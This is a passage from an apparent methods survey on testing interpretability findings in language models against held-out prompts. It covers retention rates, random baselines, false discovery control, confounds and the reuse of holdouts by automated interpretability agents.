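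*Judge Circuits* reports Wilson intervals for its flip rates and marks any rate based on 26 or fewer pairs as underpowered. On a grammar task, 2 of 8 pairs flipped in Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval from 7% to 59%, and all 26 pairs flipped in Qwen2.5-7B, with an interval from 87% to 100%. The paper marks both rates as underpowered, though the second is quite precise. It doesn't mark Gemma-3-12B's 50% flip rate on sentence similarity, which has an interval from 36% to 64%. The width of the interval is a better guide to precision than a fixed minimum number of cases.

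The Wilson formula assumes that the findings are independent, but findings about one model rarely are. Two attention heads may do the same job, and several features may respond to nearly the same concept. Researchers also usually test all the findings on the same held-out prompts, so an unusual set can raise or lower many results together. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives. One way to account for the shared prompts is to resample whole templates many times, repeat every test on each resample, and measure how much R varies.

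### What to compare a rate with

A retention rate of 60% is poor if repeating the measurement on the original kind of prompt gives 95%, but very good if it gives 62%. Researchers therefore need a ceiling, the rate they would get if only the sample had changed, and a floor, the rate they would get if the finding were meaningless. For a significance test, the ceiling is W and the floor is a/2. The formula for p shows where R falls between them.

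Other measures have no such simple formula, so researchers have to measure the ceiling and the floor. *Judge Circuits*, for example, uses the overlap between circuits traced on two halves of the same data as the ceiling. Circuits traced on reworded instructions overlapped the originals about as much, so any differences between them don't show that rewording changed the circuit.

The overlap between circuits for different tasks is a stricter baseline than the overlap between random lists of components, which would usually be much lower. At a size of 200 connections, the paper's circuits for any two judging tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared about half or more of their components. If a circuit for judging grammar shares half its components with the circuit traced on new grammar prompts, the shared half may be components that the model uses for judging anything.

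Removing random components provides another floor, which can reverse the conclusion. *Judge Circuits* removed the components that a model's rating and labelling circuits had in common, then asked the model unrelated questions about clinical knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%, but removing equally many random components lowered it to 20%, so the first drop is not strong evidence that the shared components also hold medical knowledge. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the shared components lowered accuracy from 79% to 18%, while removing random ones lowered it to 56%, so the damage exceeded the floor.

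The random baseline also needs enough data. For Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy was 85% after the researchers removed the shared components and averaged 63% after they removed random ones. That average comes from three random sets with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the comparison is very uncertain.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear floor for features. They studied TopK sparse autoencoders, which allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. In their main setting, only the 128 highest-scoring of 12,288 features could be active. They asked GPT-4o to paraphrase texts, checked the paraphrases by hand, and measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase. They focused mainly on rare features, which are active on 0.5–5% of the model's activations.

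Rare features stayed active on 69% of the true paraphrases and 45% of mismatched paraphrases, which came from a different text. Only 24 of the 69 points are therefore specific to the text. If 45% counts as no retention and 100% as full retention, the features retained about 43%.

A floor of 45% is surprising for features that are supposed to be active less than 5% of the time. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues estimated rarity from single tokens but ran the paraphrase test on an average over all the tokens in a text. Many features that are rarely active on single tokens may often be active in these averages.

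They also trained autoencoders to keep active features ranked above their closest competitors when the wording changed. This raised the rate from 69% to 75.5% on true paraphrases and from 45% to 51% on mismatched ones. The gap grew by only 1 point, so most of the improvement in this measure came from features becoming active more often on any text. Someone who saw only the rate on true paraphrases would have concluded that the features had become much more reliable.

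The paper's main measure gives lower rates for the same kind of autoencoder. Before the change in training, rare features stayed active 58.5% of the time on the texts used for tuning and 46.7% of the time on a larger collection not used for tuning. These rates may be lower than 69% partly because the measures average over features and texts differently. The 12-point gap between the two collections shows that a rate can depend heavily on which texts researchers choose, even when the autoencoders are the same.

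On this measure, the new training method raised the rate by 12.3 points on the tuning texts and 8.8 points on the held-out texts, an effect retention of 72%. Huang and colleagues had chosen the version that did best on the tuning texts out of 16, which gained 8.7 points there on average. Some of the decline is therefore probably the winner's curse, though the held-out texts were also harder for the original autoencoders.

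The floor has to resemble the finding closely enough to be a fair comparison. *What Would Falsify It?* looked for a direction in a model's activations that represented which wrong answer a misleading cue had suggested. In the strongest case, changing the activations along that direction had a much larger effect than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry. The researchers then scrambled the labels for which answer each cue had suggested and fitted another direction by the same procedure. This second direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect. If they had used only the random direction as their floor, they would have attributed the whole effect to the cue.

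## How a held-out test should be run and reported

The prompts in a held-out set stay new only while the researcher's decisions don't depend on them. The order of the steps therefore matters:

1. State the scope of the claim.
2. Divide the prompts by template.
3. Fix the criterion for passing and the power that the test needs.
4. Select components on the discovery set.
5. Freeze the list.
6. Run the held-out test once.
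7. Report every selected finding.

Erramilli (2026) followed most of these steps in *ObserverBench*, a set of tasks that check whether an estimate of what happens inside a model is good enough to guide a change to the model. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B reads three pairs such as "A red, B blue, C green", later sees one of the letters again, and should continue with the matching word. The score is a margin, calculated as the logit of the right word minus a kind of average of the two wrong words' logits. Erramilli looked for the attention heads that produce this margin.

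### Stating the scope

A scope consists of the model, the task, the range of wordings and any condition a prompt has to meet. In his first version of the task, Erramilli required Qwen to rank the right word above the other two on 95% of prompts. Qwen did so on only 92.97%, so he stopped before looking at any attention heads.

For the second version he kept the 95% threshold, wrote new prompts and defined in advance which ones were eligible. Qwen had to give the right word at least four times the probability of either alternative (a margin of log 4), and so at least two-thirds of the probability that the three words share. He generated 3,072 prompts and assigned them to separate banks before scoring any of them. From the 2,612 (85%) that passed the checks, he took 1,536 in an arbitrary but repeatable order that ignored their scores, and used them for six separate roles, including discovery,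 confirmation and the final test.

The filter was set before discovery, so it couldn't favour particular heads, but it still narrows the claim. On unfiltered prompts, the right word ranked first among all possible next tokens only 24.45% of the time. The finding is therefore about how Qwen separates the right word from two particular alternatives when it already does so clearly, and doesn't explain what Qwen would normally write.

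The filter probably also makes the effects larger, because an effect here is a drop from the normal margin, and prompts with small margins have less room to drop. The held-out prompts passed the same filter, so the test can't reveal either problem. A paper that filters its prompts should report the share that passed and, where possible, the effects on the prompts it excluded.

### Dividing prompts by template

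A random split puts sentences from every template on both sides, so testing a head on other wordings means holding back whole templates.

In a second task, which used indirect-object sentences and GPT-2 small, Erramilli held out names but not templates. He made 1,024 prompts from eight templates and used a separate set of 16 names for each stage of the work. The test shows whether predictions about the heads hold for new names, but not whether they hold for new wordings. He lists testing on unseen templates as a next step.

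A later run with eight new templates suggests that wording matters a good deal. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 87% of those sentences overall and 58% on the worst template. On new sentences from the original eight templates, it did so in 98% overall and 95% on the worst template. A head could therefore fail on a new template simply because the model barely showed the behaviour being studied. Researchers should check the model's accuracy on each held-out template before testing any component.

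Holding back some fresh sentences from the discovery templates as well lets the researcher tell inflation by selection from dependence on wording.

The test also needs enough new templates. If a researcher holds back 5 of 15 templates and the within-template correlation is 0.3, those 5 provide no more information than about 17 independent prompts, and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.69 standard deviations. A researcher who needs to detect smaller effects should write more templates before the study starts.

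### Fixing the criterion

Some researchers require a minimum effect size instead of a significance test. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduced JANUS, a procedure for finding which kinds of question a language model gets wrong. It concerns behaviour, not internals, but the selection problem is the same. JANUS compares error rates on questions with and without some property, such as a long text. It confirms a pattern if the held-out difference has the same sign as the original difference and is at least ten percentage points. The paper describes this as a reporting rule, not a significance test.

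The rule is lenient on small samples. With 60 held-out questions, half of which have the property, and a model that gets about half of all questions wrong, an irrelevant property would pass about a quarter of the time by chance. It would pass only 2.5% of the time under a 5% significance test that also required the effect to be in the original direction. In simulations based on a benchmark of long documents, with no real patterns to find, the held-out check reduced the chance of at least one false report from 23.0% to 8.5%.

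In a separate analysis of that benchmark, 20 properties showed a difference of at least ten points on the discovery set. If the held-out rule had been the only test, three of them would have passed, probably no more than chance would produce. Only one of the 20 had passed a stricter screen against shuffled data, and its difference fell from 36 points to 5.

The rule also misses many real patterns. With the sample sizes Repantis and colleagues used, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. It confirmed a true difference in 80% of simulations only when the difference was about 36 to 47 points. More data wouldn't make true differences of less than ten points reliably reportable, because the rule excludes them by design. Researchers who set a minimum size therefore still need to calculate power.

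A minimum effect size is still necessary, because a negligible effect can replicate perfectly. An attention head whose effect is 0.01 on both sets of prompts has an effect retention of 100% and still doesn't matter. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, prove a version of this for models that make predictions from tables of data. They train two models on separate data and check whether the second reproduces a pattern found in the first. Because a rule based only on the proportion reproduced can keep arbitrarily weak patterns, they also require the reproduced pattern to exceed a minimum strength, which they fix before training the second model. The three verdicts cover both concerns by requiring significance and ruling out effects below a smallest size of interest.

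The criterion should also match how someone will use the finding, so if the finding is meant to guide changes on individual prompts, the criterion should score each prompt separately. Erramilli tried to choose sets of GPT-2 small heads whose removal would lower the logit difference by a target amount on each prompt. Even choosing by every set's exact average effect found the best available set in only 3 of 30 cases, because sets with similar averages varied by different amounts from prompt to prompt.

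### Controlling the false discovery rate

A held-out test of many findings will pass some by chance. The false discovery rate is the share of reported findings that are false, averaged over many repetitions of the whole study:

FDR = average of (false findings reported / all findings reported)

The fraction of false findings counts as zero when a study reports no findings. Because the rate is an average of these fractions, any one list of findings can contain a larger share of false ones.

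The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this rate if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The researcher sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest rank r at which the p-value is no greater than

q × r / L

where q is the chosen limit, and then accepts the first r findings.

In the invented example, the test on 40 held-out prompts retains 17 of the 67 selected components. About one of the 17 is a false finding, a rate of 7%. Applying Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to the 67 held-out tests would retain about 13. This would remove most of the expected false findings but also lose about three real ones, whereas the Bonferroni correction would lose about eight real ones. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before running the test.

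Any guarantee about the final list has to cover the whole procedure, not just the discovery stage. Repantis and colleagues point out that filtering a list with a controlled false discovery rate doesn't automatically preserve that control.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies a correction of this kind to shortcuts in text classifiers, such as treating the word "never" as a sign that one sentence contradicts another. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code. The method then splits the training examples into a discovery set and a validation set. On the discovery set, it uses Fisher's exact test to check whether each pattern is associated with a label, controls the false discovery rate with Benjamini–Hochberg, and requires a minimum strength of association. Patterns that pass must meet the significance and strength requirements again on the validation set.

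These tests measure associations in the data, but not whether a classifier uses them. To test that, Ravuru and Srivastava edited sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured the change in the classifier's prediction. For a dataset of sentence pairs, the edits confirmed 9 of 10 validated patterns in BERT and 6 in a related model, RoBERTa. For two datasets of film reviews, they confirmed none of the 13 patterns that could be tested in BERT, although all 13 had replicated as associations. A feature that reliably becomes active on certain prompts could likewise have no effect on the output, so a causal claim needs an ablation on the held-out set.

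### Selecting, freezing and testing once

In the Qwen task, Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by their attention to the right word. He ablated the top 32 one at a time on a separate set of prompts, then chose eight, at most two from any layer. He based the choice on the lower end of each effect's confidence interval rather than its average, which makes a head with a noisy estimate less likely to be chosen.

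He then tested the eight heads on 256 confirmation prompts. Ablating them together lowered the margin by 3.45, compared with 0.17 for eight control heads from the same layers. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 3.05 to 3.52. He had matched the controls on attention and output size without looking at their causal effects, so they are a fair baseline.

This is strong evidence for the eight heads as a group. It doesn't give a retention rate, because it tests a single finding about all eight together. Some of the heads could contribute little on new prompts, and reporting each head's effect separately on the same prompts would have shown whether any do.

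Erramilli recorded the protocol in a private code repository before seeing any model results. He says this is "not an independent preregistration". The record helps him track what he had seen and when, but outsiders can't verify it as they could a dated public registration. A frozen record should include the list of components, the direction of each effect, the held-out prompts or the code that generates them, the exclusions, the criterion and the analysis.

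Testing once means that nobody changes these things after seeing the held-out results. Technical mistakes will still happen. In one GPT-2 analysis, Erramilli found that the frozen record lacked the file identifying the heads. He set the first measurements aside without looking at them, completed the record and repeated the run. In another analysis, the new templates failed his accuracy check. He kept every prompt, reported the failure and ran a further test on new sentences. If he had dropped the worst templates and reported the rest, he would have turned the held-out set into a discovery set. An automated agent that keeps revising its findings against one held-out set does the same, much faster.

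### Whether cross-validation is better when prompts are scarce

Splitting the prompts does the most harm when researchers can't generate more from templates. Five-fold cross-validation seems to avoid this problem. The researcher divides the prompts into five parts, selects components on four and tests them on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. In the invented example, each round would select on 32 of the 40 prompts. With the 5% test, the researcher would find about 16 of the 20 real components, compared with 12 if half the prompts were kept back.

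Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used five folds to compare rules for choosing features in four language models on eleven tasks, with up to 200 prompts per task. They used each rule to choose up to ten features, then ablated those features on held-out prompts. One rule, attribution, uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating a feature. The others rely on how a feature's activity varies with the model's output. The table shows how much larger the held-out effect was for features chosen with attribution than for those chosen with the other rules, in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

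| Attribution compared with | Average advantage | 95% interval | Cases where attribution did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.29 to 2.15 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 0.28 to 2.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.72 | 0.06 to 1.80 | 24 of 28 |
| Linear probe coefficient | 1.06 | 0.37 to 2.30 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI, a test of feature importance | 0.49 | −0.18 to 1.44 | 23 of 28 |

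The rule for choosing features clearly affects the size of their held-out effects. In GPT-2, features chosen by attribution had an average effect of 0.467, while those chosen by probe coefficient averaged 0.013. A paper that reports a retention rate for "sparse autoencoder features" without giving the selection rule omits a choice that can change the effect more than thirtyfold. The comparison with FDFI is inconclusive because its interval includes zero. Guo and colleagues designed the whole comparison before running it, but after seeing their main results.

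Most of the rules selected features separately in each fold, so the experiment tests the rules rather than any particular list of ten features. The intervals also treat the selected features as fixed, so they leave out the variation from selecting again on other prompts.

Cross-validation has the same limitation for anyone who wants to confirm named components. If a researcher reports only the components selected in all five rounds and averages each one's five held-out effects, then with folds of equal size, that average is the component's effect on all 40 prompts. Those prompts also determined which components were reported, so the average is again subject to the winner's curse. Averaging over every selection in every round avoids this bias, but the result describes the selection rule rather than any named component.

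The rounds of five-fold cross-validation aren't independent, since any two of them share three-quarters of their selection prompts. Repantis and colleagues similarly say that repeatedly splitting the same results measures sensitivity, not independent confirmation. Cross-validation also requires a selection rule that a computer can repeat without help, because a person assembling a circuit by hand in each round can't forget the other attempts.

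Splitting the prompts into discovery and test sets is better for claims about named components, and cross-validation for comparing selection methods. When prompts are scarce, a reasonable compromise is to use nearly all of them for discovery, choose the selection rule by cross-validation, and then write a few new prompts to test only the strongest findings. About ten independent prompts give 80% power to detect an effect of one standard deviation. The researcher should describe the untested findings as candidates.

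### A model report

The table below reports the invented example as a paper might. Effects are in units of the per-prompt standard deviation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | One model, on prompts from one template |
| Discovery prompts | 40 independent draws from the template |
| Held-out prompts | 40 further draws from the same template; no exclusions |
| Components screened | 1,000 |
| Selection rule | Two-sided 5% test on each component, uncorrected |
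| Findings selected | 67 |
| Criterion | Significant at 5% in the original direction, uncorrected; smallest effect of interest 0.25 |
| Retained, failed, unresolved | 17, 23, 27 |
| Retention rate | 25% (95% interval 16% to 37%) |
| Power | 89% for an effect of 0.5; 35% for an effect of 0.25 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 0.44 |
| Effect retention, all 67 findings | 32% (23% to 41%, treating the discovery average as fixed) |
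| Rate expected if no finding is real | 2.5% |
| Rate expected if every finding has an effect of 0.5 | 89% |

The report gives power for two effect sizes because the share of real findings implied by a retention rate depends on the effect size. A retention rate of 25% means that about 27% of the findings are real if the real effects are 0.5, but about 70% if they are 0.25. A real study should therefore give the expected retention rate for several plausible effect sizes.

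Results on new templates should be reported in a separate column. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar held-out test for behaviour. Its system compares a model's answers before and after a modification, proposes descriptions of what changed and tests them on held-out prompts. On one collection of prompts, it proposed 135 descriptions for each modification. On average, 108 passed for a model retrained on reasoning text and 41 for a model with edited facts.

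Pope and colleagues also report how well the validated descriptions distinguish the two models' answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the retrained model, the score was 0.74 on new prompts about the same subject and 0.69 on other subjects. For the edited model, the scores were 0.63 and 0.57. A single combined score would have hidden how close the edited model's descriptions came to guessing on other subjects.

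The summary table should come with a list of all 67 findings that gives each one's discovery effect, held-out effect, confidence interval and verdict. Readers who prefer a different minimum effect or a stricter correction can then recalculate the retention rate.

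## Findings that survive new prompts and are still wrong

If a measurement has a flaw that doesn't depend on the prompts, the flaw also affects the held-out set, and the finding still passes. A high retention rate therefore shows that a result is repeatable, but not that the researcher has explained it correctly.

### A feature that followed one word

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that might explain why GPT-2 small sometimes fails at indirect object identification. They generated 300 sentences from four templates and counted a success if the first word the model wrote was the right name. The model succeeded on 239 and failed on 61. They then used a published sparse autoencoder to compare the activity of 24,576 features on the failures and the successes.

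After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, 146 features differed significantly. Feature 17,491 differed most and was about 56 times as active on failures. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, describes it as responding to cryptographic keys. This suggested that when someone in the sentence hands over "the keys", the word activates the model's concept of encryption, which then interferes with the task.

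The generator picked the object in each sentence from a list of eight, including "a drink" and "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same counts we would expect if it only detected "the keys". It scored 0.839 as a predictor of failure, where guessing scores 0.5. A predictor that checked only whether the sentence contained "the keys" would score 0.838.

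Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the explanation by removing the feature's contribution from the model's activations on the 45 sentences. If the feature had been causing the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the model's 92.5% on the other sentences. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two.

They also trained a classifier on the model's raw activations, without the autoencoder. It predicted failure with a score of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for a classifier that used the 100 most strongly associated features. The autoencoder therefore added no predictive power. This is weaker evidence against the explanation, because the raw activations still contain whatever the feature detects, so the feature may still be relevant.

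New prompts from the same generator would not have exposed the mistake. Moghadasi and Ghaderi drew five samples of 300 sentences, and in each the model failed on 75–93% of the "keys" sentences. Feature 17,491 had the largest difference in only one sample, which they count against it. But the features that ranked first in the other samples were all in the original top five and had almost the same effect size, so a little sampling noise could have changed their order. Feature 17,491 would almost certainly have passed a held-out test that checked only whether it was still more active on failures.

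The word "keys" is a confound, a third factor that affects both the feature and the outcome. The generator puts it in about one sentence in eight, so the feature is linked to failure in every new sample, even with new names, places or templates. To expose a confound, a researcher has to vary it separately from the proposed cause. For example, adding the feature's activity to sentences about a drink would test whether it can cause failures without the word. A simpler check is to drop the sentences containing "keys". When Moghadasi and Ghaderi did this, only 5 features still differed significantly, but the test had much less power because only 19 failures were left.

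Defenders of the original explanation can object that removing one feature at one layer is a narrow test. Several other features were almost as strongly associated with failure, and if they carry the same signal, removing just one may change nothing. The damage could also happen in an earlier layer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept both points and say that the ablation rules out only the simplest causal explanation.

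The model may instead have predicted "the", which often follows "the keys to", as in "the keys to the car". The scoring counts any first word other than the right name as a failure. Comparing the model's scores for the two names, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether it had confused them.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Some methods produce convincing results on any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares them to a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, which didn't correct for multiple comparisons, found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the emotional content of the photographs.

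A network with random weights is the interpretability equivalent of the salmon. It contains no learned mechanisms, yet many interpretability methods return plausible explanations of it. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes some of these false findings, but not all.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. The researchers then randomised BERT's weights 100 times, trained probes on each random network, and calculated

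p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

This test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. All the scores came from cross-validation, so the probes on random networks had also passed a held-out test. They could pass because a random network's activations still carry information about its input. "Awful" and "superb" produce different activations even when the weights are random, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

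Trained models sometimes do better than random ones in this comparison. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks. Another test used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network, and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The trained layers therefore help, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

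The paper proposes testing every explanation against explicit alternatives of this kind. Randomising all the weights shows whether the result requires any learning, while randomising all but the embeddings shows what the later layers contribute. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model. The test takes little enough compute for routine use, since 20 random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

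The same problem affects the features that sparse autoencoders find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe features, then checked whether it could use the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated each feature. In many settings, features from randomised Pythia models scored about as well as features from trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models.

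Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Good scores are therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something real. The result doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing real, because the rest of each partly fixed autoencoder could still learn.

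The best reply to these tests comes from an older debate about image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed testing a method that maps which pixels matter to a network by comparing its maps for a trained network with its maps for one with random weights. If the maps hardly change, they can't depend much on what the trained network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that some tasks make the maps similar even if the method works. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a good map of either network may highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld therefore trained classifiers on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that had failed the original test now highlighted the right object for the trained network, and its maps clearly differed from those for a random network.

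Language models may need harder tests too. Heap and colleagues found that features in randomised models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while features in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Descriptions of the two sets of features received similar scores partly because the scoring doesn't measure how abstract a feature is.

Repeatability can also help, depending on what the researcher repeats. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. When they repeated this on a randomised GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed, though descriptions of its features could still score highly. This test repeats the autoencoder's training rather than measuring one fixed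 feature on new prompts.

A finding can therefore be true even if a random network gives the same result. A probe can read sentiment from BERT's activations, and it will still be able to on new reviews. But the experiment doesn't support the further claim that BERT has learned to compute sentiment.

### Two circuits that are faithful on every input

Comparing with random networks doesn't help when a trained network has several mechanisms that could each produce its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

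Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A and tests it by setting B to 0. The circuit gives the same output as the full network on both possible inputs, and so does a circuit that contains only B. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, even though each leaves out half of the mechanism. Testing on new inputs can't reveal the omission because the network has only two possible inputs.

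An intervention can reveal the error. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. In a real model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits, and the search settings may determine which circuit they find.

### Analysts who choose different settings

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much those settings matter. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how their high-risk systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same software would file compatible accounts. He tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

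He varied the search objective, ablation method, replacement activity, faithfulness metric, cut-off, prompt version and prompt sample, taking every option from published code. Each combination is a specification. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 8,279 (52.3%) produced no circuit that met the cut-off, so the results cover the remaining 7,561.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different statements:

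flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that give a particular statement, N is the total number of specifications, and the sum runs over all the statements. The result was 0.73. Nine different statements occurred, so the highest possible value is about 0.89. The most common statement, from 41% of the specifications, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next, from 28%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

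| Specifications compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Any two | 0.73 |
| Same sample of prompts | 0.73 |
| Same version of the prompts | 0.72 |
| Same faithfulness metric | 0.59 |
| Same circuit size | 0.27 |
| Random circuits of the same size | 0.42 |

Analysts who use the same sample of prompts disagree almost exactly as often as analysts who use different samples. This comparison doesn't show how often one analyst's statement would change on new prompts. But even if it never changed, two analysts could each report perfect retention for contradictory statements.

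Discarding specifications affects these figures because the cut-off removed only 0.3% of them under one faithfulness metric but 63–78% under the other three. That metric therefore supplies 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%. Of all the specifications that ran, only 20% produced the most common statement.

Circuit size matters even more and accounts for much of the disagreement. For circuits of equal size, the flip rate falls to 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits. But the 0.27 somewhat understates the disagreement because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections. These always produced the same statement, but so did random circuits that large, because they touch every part of the model. Excluding circuits of this size, the rate for circuits of equal size is about 0.45.

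Researchers can catch this dependence by listing the defensible settings in advance, running them all, and reporting the share that support the main claim. Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if that share reaches a fixed threshold. The lowest threshold he considers is 80%, about twice the share he found. Agreeing on one standard setting wouldn't be enough, since the flip rate is still 0.59 with a shared faithfulness metric. His figures come from one model and one task, and he had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it.

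*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that structurally different circuits performed the same computation, which is the strongest challenge to this interpretation. If Mahale's circuits did too, the conflicting statements could describe interchangeable parts of one mechanism. To check, he compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were unrelated, so he concludes that they aren't interchangeable.

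That answer is weaker than it looks because many of the circuits perform poorly. A third of the surviving specifications produced circuits with only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Two circuits that perform near chance will make unrelated errors whatever mechanism the model uses. A fairer test would first require every circuit to reach the same faithfulness on held-out prompts and then count how often the statements still conflict.

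## What low retention means for automated interpretability

Automated methods make choices like those in Mahale's specifications across thousands of components, and often nobody reviews the individual results. If few of the findings hold on new prompts, users need to know whether to discard them all or test each one before relying on it.

### From one-shot labels to interpretability agents

In one-shot labelling, the simplest automated method, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict which sentences, or which words within them, activate the feature.

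Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 labels that Delphi, a widely used labelling library, produced for features of Gemma-2 2B. They judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about which word comes next, three were hard to read, and two were factually wrong. One likely reason some labels were too broad or too narrow is that labels are based on a feature's strongest activations. The weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of all activations, look much noisier.

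An interpretability agent is a language model with tools for running experiments on another model. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one on Claude Opus 4.1 (2025). They gave it 20 prompts from a task, along with a list of components that earlier researchers had identified. For each component, the agent inspected attention patterns, patched activations and checked which words the intermediate activations favoured. It then wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments, repeating the process until it settled on a description of the component. It made about 14 tool calls per component.

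*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which also chooses which features to study. Given a request such as "find features related to Spanish", it tests which features are more active on one group of prompts than on the others. A second agent then writes 12 prompts that should activate a promising feature and 12 that shouldn't. This agent scores its description of the feature on seven measures, revises the description and tries again.

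Agents can screen far more candidates than a person could. The dictionary that Tan, He and colleagues (2026) used in *SAEScientist-Bench* has 131,072 features, so testing each one at the 5% significance level would select about 6,550 of them even if none had any effect. To limit such false positives, InterpAgent uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and a minimum effect size.

The correction doesn't cover the prompts that an agent writes for itself. If an agent's hypothesis is that a feature detects Spanish verbs of desire, it will write sentences with such verbs and check that the feature responds. This can show that the description fits some of the feature's activity, but it will miss whatever else activates the feature unless the agent also looks for it. Haklay and colleagues' agent did test more widely. For a head from the indirect object task, it replaced the people with a company and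 its client to see whether the head's behaviour depended on human names.

### Consulting one held-out set many times

An agent can revise a finding and retest it on the same held-out prompts within minutes. Doing so, which statisticians call adaptive reuse, makes those prompts part of the discovery set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the danger of reusing held-out data. The experiment generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and held out half of the cases. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. About 500 attributes pass that filter by chance. A classifier that combined 500 attributes scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier can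 average better than 50% on new cases with random labels.

Each attribute has a chance correlation of only about 0.015 in the held-out half, but the filter ensures that all 500 correlations have the right sign, so their effects add up. An agent would make the same mistake if it dropped every head that failed on the held-out prompts, then reported the faithfulness of the remaining circuit on those same prompts.

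The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose, the reusable holdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both sets and compares the difference with a slightly randomised threshold.
3. If the two values are close, the program returns the discovery value, so the analyst learns only that the sets agree.
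4. If they differ, it returns the held-out value with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering. In the experiment with random labels, this procedure prevented the inflated score. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of disagreements it can correct grows no faster than the square of that size.

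This suits an analyst whose findings mostly hold. When retention is low, most questions end in a disagreement and the budget soon runs out. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a stricter rule for this case. The program reports only whether each finding passed, and the analyst stops after a few findings have passed.

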